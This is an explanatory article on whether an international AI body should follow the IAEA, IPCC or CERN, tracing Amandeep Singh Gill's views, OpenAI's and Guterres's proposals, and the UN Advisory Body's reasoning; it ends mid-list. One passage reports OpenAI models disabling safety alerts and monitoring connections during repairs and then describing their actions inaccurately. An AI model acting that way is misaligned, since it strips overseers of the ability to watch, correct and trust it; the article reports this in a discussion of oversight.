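# Amandeep Singh Gill on whether AI needs an IPCC, an IAEA or a CERN

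## The three institutions and how they became models for AI

Amandeep Singh Gill is the United Nations' envoy for digital and emerging technologies. Since 2023 he has led the UN's work on whether governments need a new international body for artificial intelligence (AI) and what form it should take. Three existing institutions are often proposed as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for governments. The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) is a physics laboratory in Geneva that its member states fund and run together. Because the three do very different work, choosing one as a model partly decides what the AI body would be for.

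Gill came to the question from arms control. He earned an engineering degree in electronics and communications at Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. His doctorate at King's College London was on nuclear learning in multilateral forums, according to the introduction to Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). Nuclear learning is, roughly, how governments' understanding of nuclear weapons changes as they negotiate. His book *Nuclear Security Summits: A History* (2020), listed in the World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, is about a series of meetings between 2010 and 2016 on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists.

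From 2016 to 2018 Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and chaired the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The group's 125 states produced no binding rules, but they agreed on ten guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons. Gill told the Carnegie Council that going straight to a treaty can take so long that the technology moves on, and that the result may be a weak common denominator. He preferred to "get what you can and then you build on top of that." He conceded that, apart from the weapons reviews some countries carry out, nobody could check whether states followed the principles. After a year running the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation and a period working in digital health, he became the Secretary-General's technology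 envoy in June 2022.

### The IAEA: inspection in return for access

The IAEA is best known for inspections, but its founders intended it to distribute nuclear material. In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect the material from advanced countries and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957 but never took on this role, because states started their own programmes and the United States and the Soviet Union supplied others directly. It developed an inspection system instead. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies for AI policy, calls the system "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised."

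The system is called safeguards. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes the procedure in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It begins with an agreement to accept safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires of every member state without nuclear weapons. The state then declares the types, amounts and locations of its material. A separate document for each facility sets how often inspectors may visit and where inside they may go.

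The agency then checks the declaration. Its roughly 200 inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. They seal material so that tampering shows, take samples and review camera footage, while analysts at headquarters study satellite images. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Each yearly cycle ends with the agency drawing conclusions about whether states are keeping their commitments, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*.

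If records and observations differ by a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the discrepancy goes to the agency's director general as a possible anomaly. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The state gets a chance to explain. If its explanation fails, the matter can reach the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states decide most questions by simple majority and without a veto. The Board can demand a remedy, suspend assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency's statute says the Board "shall" report a breach, but the model safeguards agreement says it "may", and Heinonen writes that in practice the Board decides for itself.

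In the current case, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Board had already found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities, because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Russia and China voted against the report and hold vetoes in the Council, so Murphy thought concrete action there unlikely. At the time of the vote, Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed enrichment plants. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the strikes began, and it is unclear how much of it survived.

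So the system is strong at measuring what a state has declared, but much weaker at finding secret sites and punishing violations. Finding a secret site usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks, as noted in UNIDIR's report, and it relies partly on information from member states. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, the agency drew up a voluntary Additional Protocol that gives it wider access. None of the eight states whose non-compliance had come before the Board by 2020 had the protocol in force at the time. Punishment depends on the great powers agreeing.

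According to Findlay, states accept limits on their sovereignty because in return they get an orderly system and help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. By September 2023 the agency had 178 members. But the terms are unequal, because the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards only by voluntary offer. Findlay advises the designers of any AI regime to avoid a permanent split between "haves" and "have nots."

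An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have the task of control. It would need the power to find out what developers are building and to raise the alarm when they break agreed limits. OpenAI's leaders and UN Secretary-General António Guterres both drew this analogy in the spring and summer of 2023.

### The IPCC: scientists write, governments approve

The UN set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess the published science of climate change for governments. It has no inspectors and does no research of its own. Scientists around the world do the assessment work. The IPCC's regular budget is about $8.5 million a year and its secretariat has 14 people, according to Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona in Microsoft's volume.

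Member governments first agree on a report's outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of elected scientists, picks the authors. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the authors assess the relevant literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work, and state their level of confidence in their findings. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Some chapters receive thousands of comments, and at the end the IPCC publishes all of them with the authors' replies.

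In an unusual final step, government delegates go line by line through each report's Summary for Policymakers, the short text that ministers and journalists actually read, until they agree on it. The report's authors attend to help keep every change consistent with the underlying report, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. Governments endorse the long report through a lighter process, without negotiating individual sentences.

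This procedure makes it hard for governments to disown sentences they have approved, but it also lets them keep blunt ones out. During the approval of the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was dropped, according to a journalist's account quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The full report underlying the summary limits the damage, though far fewer people read it.

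The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, played a key part in the UN climate convention of 1992, and many governments and companies now quote targets from its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Yearly greenhouse gas emissions nevertheless rose from the equivalent of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1988 to almost 55 billion in 2022. Agreement on the facts made negotiations possible but did not settle them. The IPCC is also slow, taking five to seven years to complete a full round of reports.

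In an AI equivalent of the IPCC, experts would write a common account of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and governments that disagree about most other things would accept it. Like the IPCC, the body would aim to inform policy without prescribing it.

### CERN: one laboratory, many owners

Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and the organisation began in 1954. It now has 25 member states, whose contributions depend on national income (in 2024, an average over the preceding three years). Under CERN's scale of contributions for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the members' total, France 13.0% (159.7 million Swiss francs) and Estonia 0.17% (about 2.1 million).

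CERN's members pay into a common budget in cash. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former CERN director-general, argues in his chapter for Microsoft that this matters more than it sounds. At ITER, the international fusion reactor project in France, members mostly contribute components instead, and splitting large parts among suppliers in several countries has raised costs and caused technical problems. CERN can put contracts out to tender, though it gives firms from countries that have won too little business a chance to match the lowest bid, because governments want some of their money spent at home.

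Each member state sends two delegates to the governing Council, typically a government official and a scientist. Most decisions formally need a two-thirds majority, though the delegates usually reach consensus. Recommendations on finance need the backing of members that together provide 70% of the contributions, which gives the largest contributors extra protection.

CERN gives its members equipment that hundreds of institutions share. It builds the accelerators, and the national funding agencies behind each experiment pay for it, whether or not their country is a member. According to CERN's *Member States*, over 600 institutes and universities use the facilities. CERN (2025) counted 7,704 users from institutes in its member states at the end of 2024, and 2,101 from the United States, which is only an observer. Italy had the most users of any member state, with 1,657.

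Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Politics has still affected CERN. Its Council decided to let cooperation with Russia and Belarus lapse when the existing agreements expired in 2024.

A CERN for AI would do joint research. Llewellyn Smith points out that it would be quicker to build than an accelerator, since it would consist mostly of staff and computing power that it could buy. CERN's openness clause would be much harder to copy, because particle physics has few direct military uses, whereas an army can use the same general-purpose AI model as a hospital.

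### Four kinds of body in one scheme

In July 2023, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities put these models, and one more, into a single scheme. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that might need to be done internationally, from safety research to controlling the inputs of AI such as chips, and then groups them into four possible bodies.

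A Commission on Frontier AI would follow the IPCC's model and build expert consensus on the most capable AI systems. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" supports that aim but doubts that an IPCC-style body is the right way to achieve it. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin in 2023. Without an established discipline behind them, government-nominated experts would find it harder to resist political pressure. The paper suggests that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

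An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" may mean something much milder than inspection, because monitoring can take several forms. In the mildest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The aviation and money-laundering bodies check whether a country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Only the most intrusive form, in which inspectors look for large data centres and visit them, resembles the IAEA's safeguards. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder with each step towards inspection.

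A fourth proposal is a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies to spread access to AI. Its model is Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies so that low-income countries can vaccinate their people. The Collaborative would acquire or develop AI systems for countries that the market serves badly, provide them at affordable prices, and help with the training and infrastructure to use them. But the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous to share, and access alone would do little for a country without reliable internet or trained staff.

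The fourth body, an AI Safety Project, is modelled on CERN and ITER. It would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models so they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. This is a narrower task than building the most powerful models, which the paper assigns, with a "maybe", to the Collaborative. Companies might refuse access to their models because outsiders could copy them, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the firms building the systems.

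The scheme does not require choosing only one of the four institutions. The Commission and the Safety Project are an obvious pair, since the Commission could synthesise the Safety Project's research. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggested offering the Collaborative's technology to countries that accept stricter rules, which is the nuclear bargain divided between two organisations. They did not claim that their grouping was the best, and they left open whether existing institutions could do the work. A year later, after its own case studies, Microsoft similarly concluded that it is better to ask which functions AI needs than which institution it most resembles.

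Gill referred to the paper in an interview with TIME on 30 August 2023, while his office was sorting nominations for the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. He said it would be up to that group of experts to determine which of the models, if any, was suitable.

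## The case for an AI agency like the IAEA

Before Gill's office had picked any experts, the IAEA model had two influential supporters. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General and Gill's superior, welcomed the idea, though he and Altman wanted rather different things from it.

### OpenAI's threshold

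Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the proposal in a short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because they saw a possible threat to humanity's survival, they argued that the world could not wait for something to go wrong before acting.

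They expected that the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA". Any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a system and set the security it required. Those last two powers go beyond those of the IAEA, which checks and reports but cannot license a reactor or order its closure.

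Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could work without licences or audits. OpenAI thought the systems of 2023 would create great value and carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, which societies already had ways of handling. It also feared that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would "water down the focus" on the dangerous ones. A threshold also has a practical advantage, because the largest models take a great deal of computing power and electricity to train. The post suggested that tracking both gave "some hope" that such an agency could work. It did not say where the threshold should be.

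The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions to individual countries, such as, in OpenAI's example, what an AI should be allowed to say. This makes political sense because governments that disagree about censorship might still agree on preventing a catastrophe.

OpenAI also suggested that companies first adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into practice. The new organisation might also back an agreement to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. As an alternative to that limit, OpenAI mentioned a single project, closer to CERN, that major governments would set up and many existing efforts would join.

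The three founders thought stopping the development of superintelligence altogether was unworkable, because the benefits were too attractive, the cost of building it was falling every year, and more and more developers were trying to build it. A ban would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Supervising a limited number of very large projects seemed more manageable.

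### Altman's calls in 2026

Altman returned to the idea on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He expected that "the world may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). His wording was no firmer than in 2023, but he now stressed that the body must be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances.

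His forecast explains the stress on speed. He said early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He added that these guesses could be wrong. If he is roughly right, the new body should work faster than the IAEA, which draws its conclusions about states once a year. An AI developer can release several models in that time.

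In New Delhi Altman also warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". The concern came up again in October, when he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that story, Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), the proposals are an international body like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI labs, and a single company getting so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. Altman leaned towards the international body, rejected the third proposal and hoped to settle on a direction within a year. The account comes from two people with knowledge of the meeting, so it is weaker evidence than his public statements, but it is consistent with them.

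Those statements have lately been about standards and limits. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limit proposed in 2023 was on how fast AI progressed rather than how capable it became.

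An agreement among labs would fit the voluntary first stage of the 2023 plan. So would the standards body for frontier AI that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to set up. Huxiu expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. In October, the companies were still arguing about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others.

### What Guterres endorsed

Guterres first endorsed an AI agency like the IAEA on 12 June 2023, at a press briefing about lies and hatred on digital platforms. His prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), does not mention an agency. In it, he promises three agreements, including an "Accord on the global governance of AI", with solutions based on human rights.

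Later in the briefing, Guterres said he "would be favorable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today", Global News reported. He called the model "very interesting" but pointed out that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations." He did not describe what powers the agency would have. He also said he intended to set up an advisory body to prepare possible initiatives, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023).

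Guterres shared some of Altman's fears. AI must not become "a monster that nobody will be able to control", he said in remarks recorded in UNifeed's *UN / GUTERRES INFORMATION INTEGRITY* (2023). But he insisted that generative AI should not distract governments from the damage digital technology was already doing. He wanted all AI applications to be safe and to comply with human rights obligations, whereas the agency OpenAI proposed would not have covered most of them. However, he made his human rights demands of technology companies and as part of other agreements, and did not say that the agency would be responsible for them.

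Guterres was more specific on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on the threats AI poses to peace, convened by the United Kingdom. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023). He named the IAEA as a possible model, along with the civil aviation body ICAO and the IPCC. The entity would help countries get the most out of AI, reduce its risks and run any monitoring they agreed on. It could also support joint work on AI tools for sustainable development.

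Guterres's proposal is broader than Altman's. OpenAI proposed only IAEA-style inspections for a few extremely powerful systems. Guterres wanted help for countries as well, and a body that combined his three models would also assess the science and set technical standards.

### What Guterres has asked for since

In October 2023 Guterres launched the Advisory Body, the expert group to which Gill had deferred, and called it the starting point. After that he increasingly promoted the institutions that governments were willing to create. In September 2025 he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states, and described a system with three pillars: policy, science and capacity. At the India summit where Altman asked for something like an IAEA, Guterres announced the 40 members of a new Scientific Panel. He also said the future of AI could not be "left to the whims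 of a few billionaires", according to the UN's text of *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*.

On 1 July 2026, as the Panel published its first assessment, he told governments not to wait. He argued in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and their people would have in the outcome.

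Five days later he spoke at the Dialogue's first full meeting in Geneva, but did not ask for an agency or mention the IAEA. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the UN's text of the speech, lists four priorities. On safety, he wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He set red lines on human rights and insisted that people make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. On transparency, he asked companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems.

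The remaining priority, capacity, was about access. Private investors had put almost half a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure in the previous year, and Guterres called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. He said he would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 states had already nominated centres for a network to share knowledge. Access and human rights are central to what he wants, but in Geneva he pursued them through a fund, a network and agreed rules.

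Guterres once cited nuclear energy, along with aviation and medicine, as a technology that people trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". That is an argument for accountability in general, which governments can provide through national regulators as well as an international agency.

By November the UN chief was asking for something closer to supervision. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither article names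 an organisation to do the evaluations.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres made much the same request to the Security Council the next day. Verification and independent evaluation are an inspectorate's work, so he now wants some of the functions of an IAEA without asking for a new agency to perform them. His term ends in December 2026, which leaves the matter to his successor.

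### The argument they share

Despite their differences, Altman and Guterres both start from the fact that no country can manage the danger alone. In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. According to allAfrica, she said yes, and also wanted her government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. But Barbados has no authority to inspect a lab in California before an attack. OpenAI looked beyond national law because, with costs falling and developers multiplying, strict rules in one country would not stop a dangerous project in another.

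Competition makes this worse. In September 2026 Altman joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX in calling for a slowdown. A few weeks later he reportedly told his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while waiting for everyone to coordinate. The two positions are compatible if a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful rival. Each developer would then need assurance that the others were slowing down too, which inspectors could provide. Dominican Republic Post reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to move at full speed, so promises among the willing may not be enough. The United States and China are in a similar position, each trying to get ahead.

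Developers may also be unable to supervise their own systems well enough. In two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October, its models wrongly switched off safety alerts and connections to monitoring systems while helping with repairs. They then gave answers that did not match their actions, according to Huxiu, and the company had no satisfactory explanation. With an outside inspector, the public would not have to depend on the company to report such incidents, though the inspector might not have prevented them.

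The case for starting early is that such institutions take years to build. The IAEA opened more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it, and the treaty that made its safeguards compulsory for most states took another 13 years. If governments had begun work on an AI agency on the day of Altman's speech in New Delhi and moved as fast as the IAEA's founders, it would open in 2029 at the earliest. Altman forecasts that early superintelligence could exist by then. Guterres also warns against delay, though he worries more about the concentration of power than about a date. He said in Geneva that "the longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets."

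## What Gill says about each model

Gill has discussed the three models mainly in interviews and speeches, often in only a sentence or two. He has been most specific about CERN, which he tried to imitate in health research before he became the UN's envoy. His remarks on the IAEA are brief, although his background is in nuclear diplomacy.

### The IAEA: control that could expand

On 30 August 2023 Gill told TIME that he had studied the IAEA's history and did not believe there was "a cut and paste" for AI. But he added that if the risk grew, "you could accordion in the international control", meaning roughly that an international body could start with few powers and gain more when governments needed it to.

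He was agreeing with Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Drexel thought countries might not accept a substantial agreement until there had been a serious AI incident. He suggested that they first set up a body with few obligations for its members, so that when an incident came they would only need to agree on extra powers.

That agreement could still fail. The IAEA gained wider access after it missed Iraq's weapons programme, but only in states that volunteered for it. TIME does not report how much risk Gill would consider enough, or who would decide.

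Gill told the Carnegie Council in February 2023 that the traditional methods of arms control "may not work in this space." He gave the example of an algorithm that helps doctors assess health risks. Its performance changes because it keeps learning after a regulator has certified it, whereas a store of plutonium changes very little between inspections. Someone therefore has to decide when the algorithm needs certifying again. Companies also keep their data and algorithms secret, as armies do, and no international body does for military AI what a national drug regulator does for medicines.

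Gill does think nuclear history shows the value of cooperating early. He told the Carnegie Council about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. By his account, one side in the Cold War deliberately leaked the technology to the other because both were safer if both had it. He wanted a place where governments could share their experience of AI, including mishaps, in the same spirit.

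In a July 2024 interview for TIME's profile *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he also said that governments had missed a chance to prevent the nuclear arms race at talks in London in the mid-1950s, and that they acted only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, almost as an emergency measure. With AI, he wanted at least "some bare minimum of collaboration" before a crisis, so that rival powers got used to working together. This reasoning also supports creating a small body that can grow.

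Even so, TIME reported that in 2023 he and Guterres believed the UN would need an AI agency, though they had not settled its tasks or structure. He hoped the Advisory Body would give governments enough information to decide by the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting of world leaders in September 2024. He called the summit "the right moment for this agency to be created."

The Advisory Body's terms of reference already allowed its final report to recommend "functions, form, and timelines" for such an agency. Aki Enkenberg, an official at Finland's foreign ministry, called this a "hasty move", because nobody had yet checked whether existing UN bodies could do the work. Gill denied that the wording biased the outcome.

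By late October he sounded more cautious. In *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, Henshall (2023) reports him saying that the experts' advice could shape an agency if there was political will for one at the summit. That month *Global AI Governance and the UN* (Nabil, 2023) still listed him with Guterres among the supporters of a global agency, which was fair if "agency" did not mean a copy of the IAEA.

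### The IPCC: assessments that keep up with the technology

Gill argues for regular scientific assessment because AI develops so quickly. When TIME asked him in the July 2024 interview how governments could respond to a technology that develops much faster than their rules, he said they needed "almost constant 'software reboots'", meaning they must keep updating their understanding of what AI is and what it implies. A new international scientific panel would help by publishing regular, unbiased assessments.

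Gill thinks negotiators are particularly far behind in their knowledge of AI. He told TIME that regulators often know less than developers, and diplomats and ministers even less. Earlier, he told the Carnegie Council that the UN is slow partly because it seeks consensus among countries whose understanding of an issue differs. If he is right, a common assessment could speed up negotiations as well as inform them.

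TIME compared the proposed panel to the IPCC, but Gill did not name the IPCC in his answer. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body's final report, makes the comparison explicitly, citing the IPCC and a UN committee on atomic radiation as precedents. The Advisory Body proposed an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for the constant updating Gill has in mind.

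He did not expect reports to be enough and also wanted companies to discuss problems with officials, so that "people walk out of the room with some ideas about how to respond." He said companies might not admit to a problem openly for fear that governments would start writing regulations, but might quietly fix it. This approach depends heavily on goodwill, and in the same interview he acknowledged that purely voluntary commitments widen the "accountability gap".

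In 2026 Gill gave scientific assessment a broader purpose. That February, he and Guterres presented the 40 candidates for the UN's Scientific Panel to journalists, according to Global Issues' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026). Later that month, Gill said that "proactive, science-led" governance could speed up AI's benefits as well as restrain its risks, Cheney reports in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (2026). He said it could identify where AI would do the most good soonest and warn governments about problems such as job losses before they arrived. He described such work up to then as "ad hoc".

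When the Panel published its first findings in July, Gill stressed inequality. In a statement accompanying the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, he wrote that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. He thought these facts were now "impossible to set aside," but emissions have risen since the IPCC's first reports, which is a reason to doubt that.

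### CERN: the model he tried himself

Gill was most positive about the body for joint research, of the four that Ho and colleagues had proposed. He told TIME in August 2023 that joint research was a "classic kind of international collaboration problem" in which a UN agency might play a role.

In February 2023 Gill told the Carnegie Council that countries should build "data commons" for health, education, farming and the green transition. They would pool data, trained people and computing infrastructure for research that was not mainly about AI safety. One use would be to breed crops that can withstand climate change, much as international science had supported the green revolution of the 1950s and 1960s. He almost certainly called this "CERN for AI", a phrase he credited to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, though the transcript reads "Son for AI".

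Unlike CERN's, the infrastructure would be spread across many countries. Gill did not want poorer countries to have to upload their data to a few centres elsewhere and take little part in the research. He had already worked on this design at the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), the Geneva-based network he led until he joined the UN in 2022. In his foreword to I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2021*, he described its first research centres as a step towards a "distributed CERN" for digital health and AI.

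CERN brings scientists to one set of machines, whereas I-DAIR wanted to leave the scientists and the data where they were and link them. The system was to be federated, meaning researchers could learn from data held in several places without collecting it all in one. I-DAIR summed this up as "data stays local but knowledge serves everyone." At least two of its centres, called hubs, would agree on a health problem and study it with local expertise and records.

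By the end of 2021, I-DAIR had agreed on seven hubs, in Geneva, Singapore, New Delhi, Santiago, Tunis, Nairobi and Johannesburg. It had signed agreements with 39 partners in 20 countries. UN organisations such as the World Health Organization took part, but I-DAIR was not meant to be a UN platform.

Charitable foundations funded I-DAIR. Mehdi Snène, who ran it temporarily after Gill left, wrote in *CEO Report 2022-2023* that Fondation Botnar gave 7 million Swiss francs and the Wellcome Trust £2 million for the three-year start-up phase. Together that is less than a tenth of what France alone owes CERN for 2026. Snène also reported plans for 35 to 40 hubs and a fund of $200–300 million over five years. Governments would provide most of the fund, and small states and poorer countries would contribute $35–40 million as early founders.

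I-DAIR changed course before it came close to that size. It became an independent Swiss foundation in February 2023, and Ricardo Baptista Leite, a Portuguese doctor and former politician, took over as chief executive in May. According to I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2023*, it renamed itself HealthAI in October and turned to helping governments regulate AI in health. Some research projects were adapted to the new strategy and others ended. HealthAI planned to start certifying countries' regulatory bodies in the strategy's third year, a role more like that of the aviation agency ICAO than that of CERN.

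Gill had left the year before, so the change is not evidence of his own views, and it does not prove that a distributed CERN cannot work. I-DAIR attributed the new direction to changing needs in global health. It did get the first piece of its shared research infrastructure running in Nairobi, a powerful workstation with software that lets health researchers train AI models without writing code. But one workstation is a very small test of the idea, and unlike CERN, I-DAIR had no member states paying into a common budget.

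In its final report, the UN Advisory Body proposed a "distributed-CERN" for AI, a network of centres that would share computing power, data and training, ideally with at least one or two in each region. Gill probably had some influence on this, since he was one of the body's 39 members and had used nearly the same phrase three years earlier.

### A network instead of a single centre

Gill applies much the same thinking to governance. In September 2023, within weeks of calling the summit the right moment for an agency, he told Peltz (2023), in the interview *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, that countries needed to agree on what kind of "agile, distributed model" should govern AI. The two statements are compatible, because an agency could coordinate a network without doing all the work itself.

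His remarks to the Carnegie Council suggest how such a network might work. Health regulators in different countries were already drawing up their own rules for AI. He wanted to bring what they and other sectors learned into a "common area" and then pass the lessons back to each field. A drug regulator and a transport regulator would keep their own powers but would not each have to discover the same problem.

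In the interview with Peltz, he also explained how the UN could pressure governments without using inspectors. Human rights treaties, he said, already obliged the governments that had signed them to prevent AI features from excluding communities or violating people's rights, and new commitments on AI could be linked to those duties. He worried most that people would be deluded about AI's abilities and that technological and economic power would end up in a few hands. An inspectorate for the most dangerous systems would do little about either problem, whereas a network that gave more countries skills and a say might help with the second.

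The word "networked" comes from the Advisory Body, which made it one of its five guiding principles. The Tribune's *UN tech envoy Amandeep Singh Gill calls for inclusive, unified global AI* reports that Gill repeated all five in New Delhi in April 2025, including that AI governance should be "universal, networked" and based on adaptive cooperation between governments and others. He was presenting an agreed UN position, so the speech is weaker evidence of his personal preference than the interviews. He also warned that countries were adopting different rules and competing for control of data and computing power. He wanted a coherent global framework that still respected national sovereignty.

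In February 2026 he told Cheney that AI governance had shifted towards a "member state-owned approach". He was describing the current situation, but he seemed comfortable with it, since he hoped that many more countries would each lead on some part of the problem. He also admitted that having dozens of forums at once meant fragmentation. In these remarks he did not explain how such a network would deal with a powerful country or company that refused to take part.

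### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

The Advisory Body had a year to work out what governments should do. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity, with a small secretariat in Gill's office. They were told to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures. They held 18 specialist sessions with more than 500 experts.

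The Advisory Body considered an agency but decided, mainly for political reasons, not to recommend one "currently". During the consultations, members found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization." They concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Besides the scientific panel and the network of centres, they proposed a policy dialogue, a fund, an exchange for technical standards and a framework for training data. A small AI office under the Secretary-General would act as the "glue".

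They also had technical objections to copying the IAEA. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, whereas AI is a loose term for software with an enormous range of uses. States control much of the nuclear equipment, but the most powerful AI systems belong to companies as well as states. The IAEA deals with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the experts expected AI weapons to be neither. They considered CERN a better model for sharing benefits, but thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics. Like Microsoft's study, they advised governments to choose the functions first and worry less about which institution to imitate.

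Carme Artigas, Spain's former state secretary for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired the group with James Manyika of Google and gave a more confident explanation. She said the members felt that existing frameworks were enough to accomplish their goals, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. The report gives a slightly different reason, a lack of appetite for an agency. A frightening incident could quickly change that, whereas if existing institutions are sufficient, only their failure would justify an agency.

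The experts did not rule out an agency for good. They thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, and they suggested three possible thresholds:

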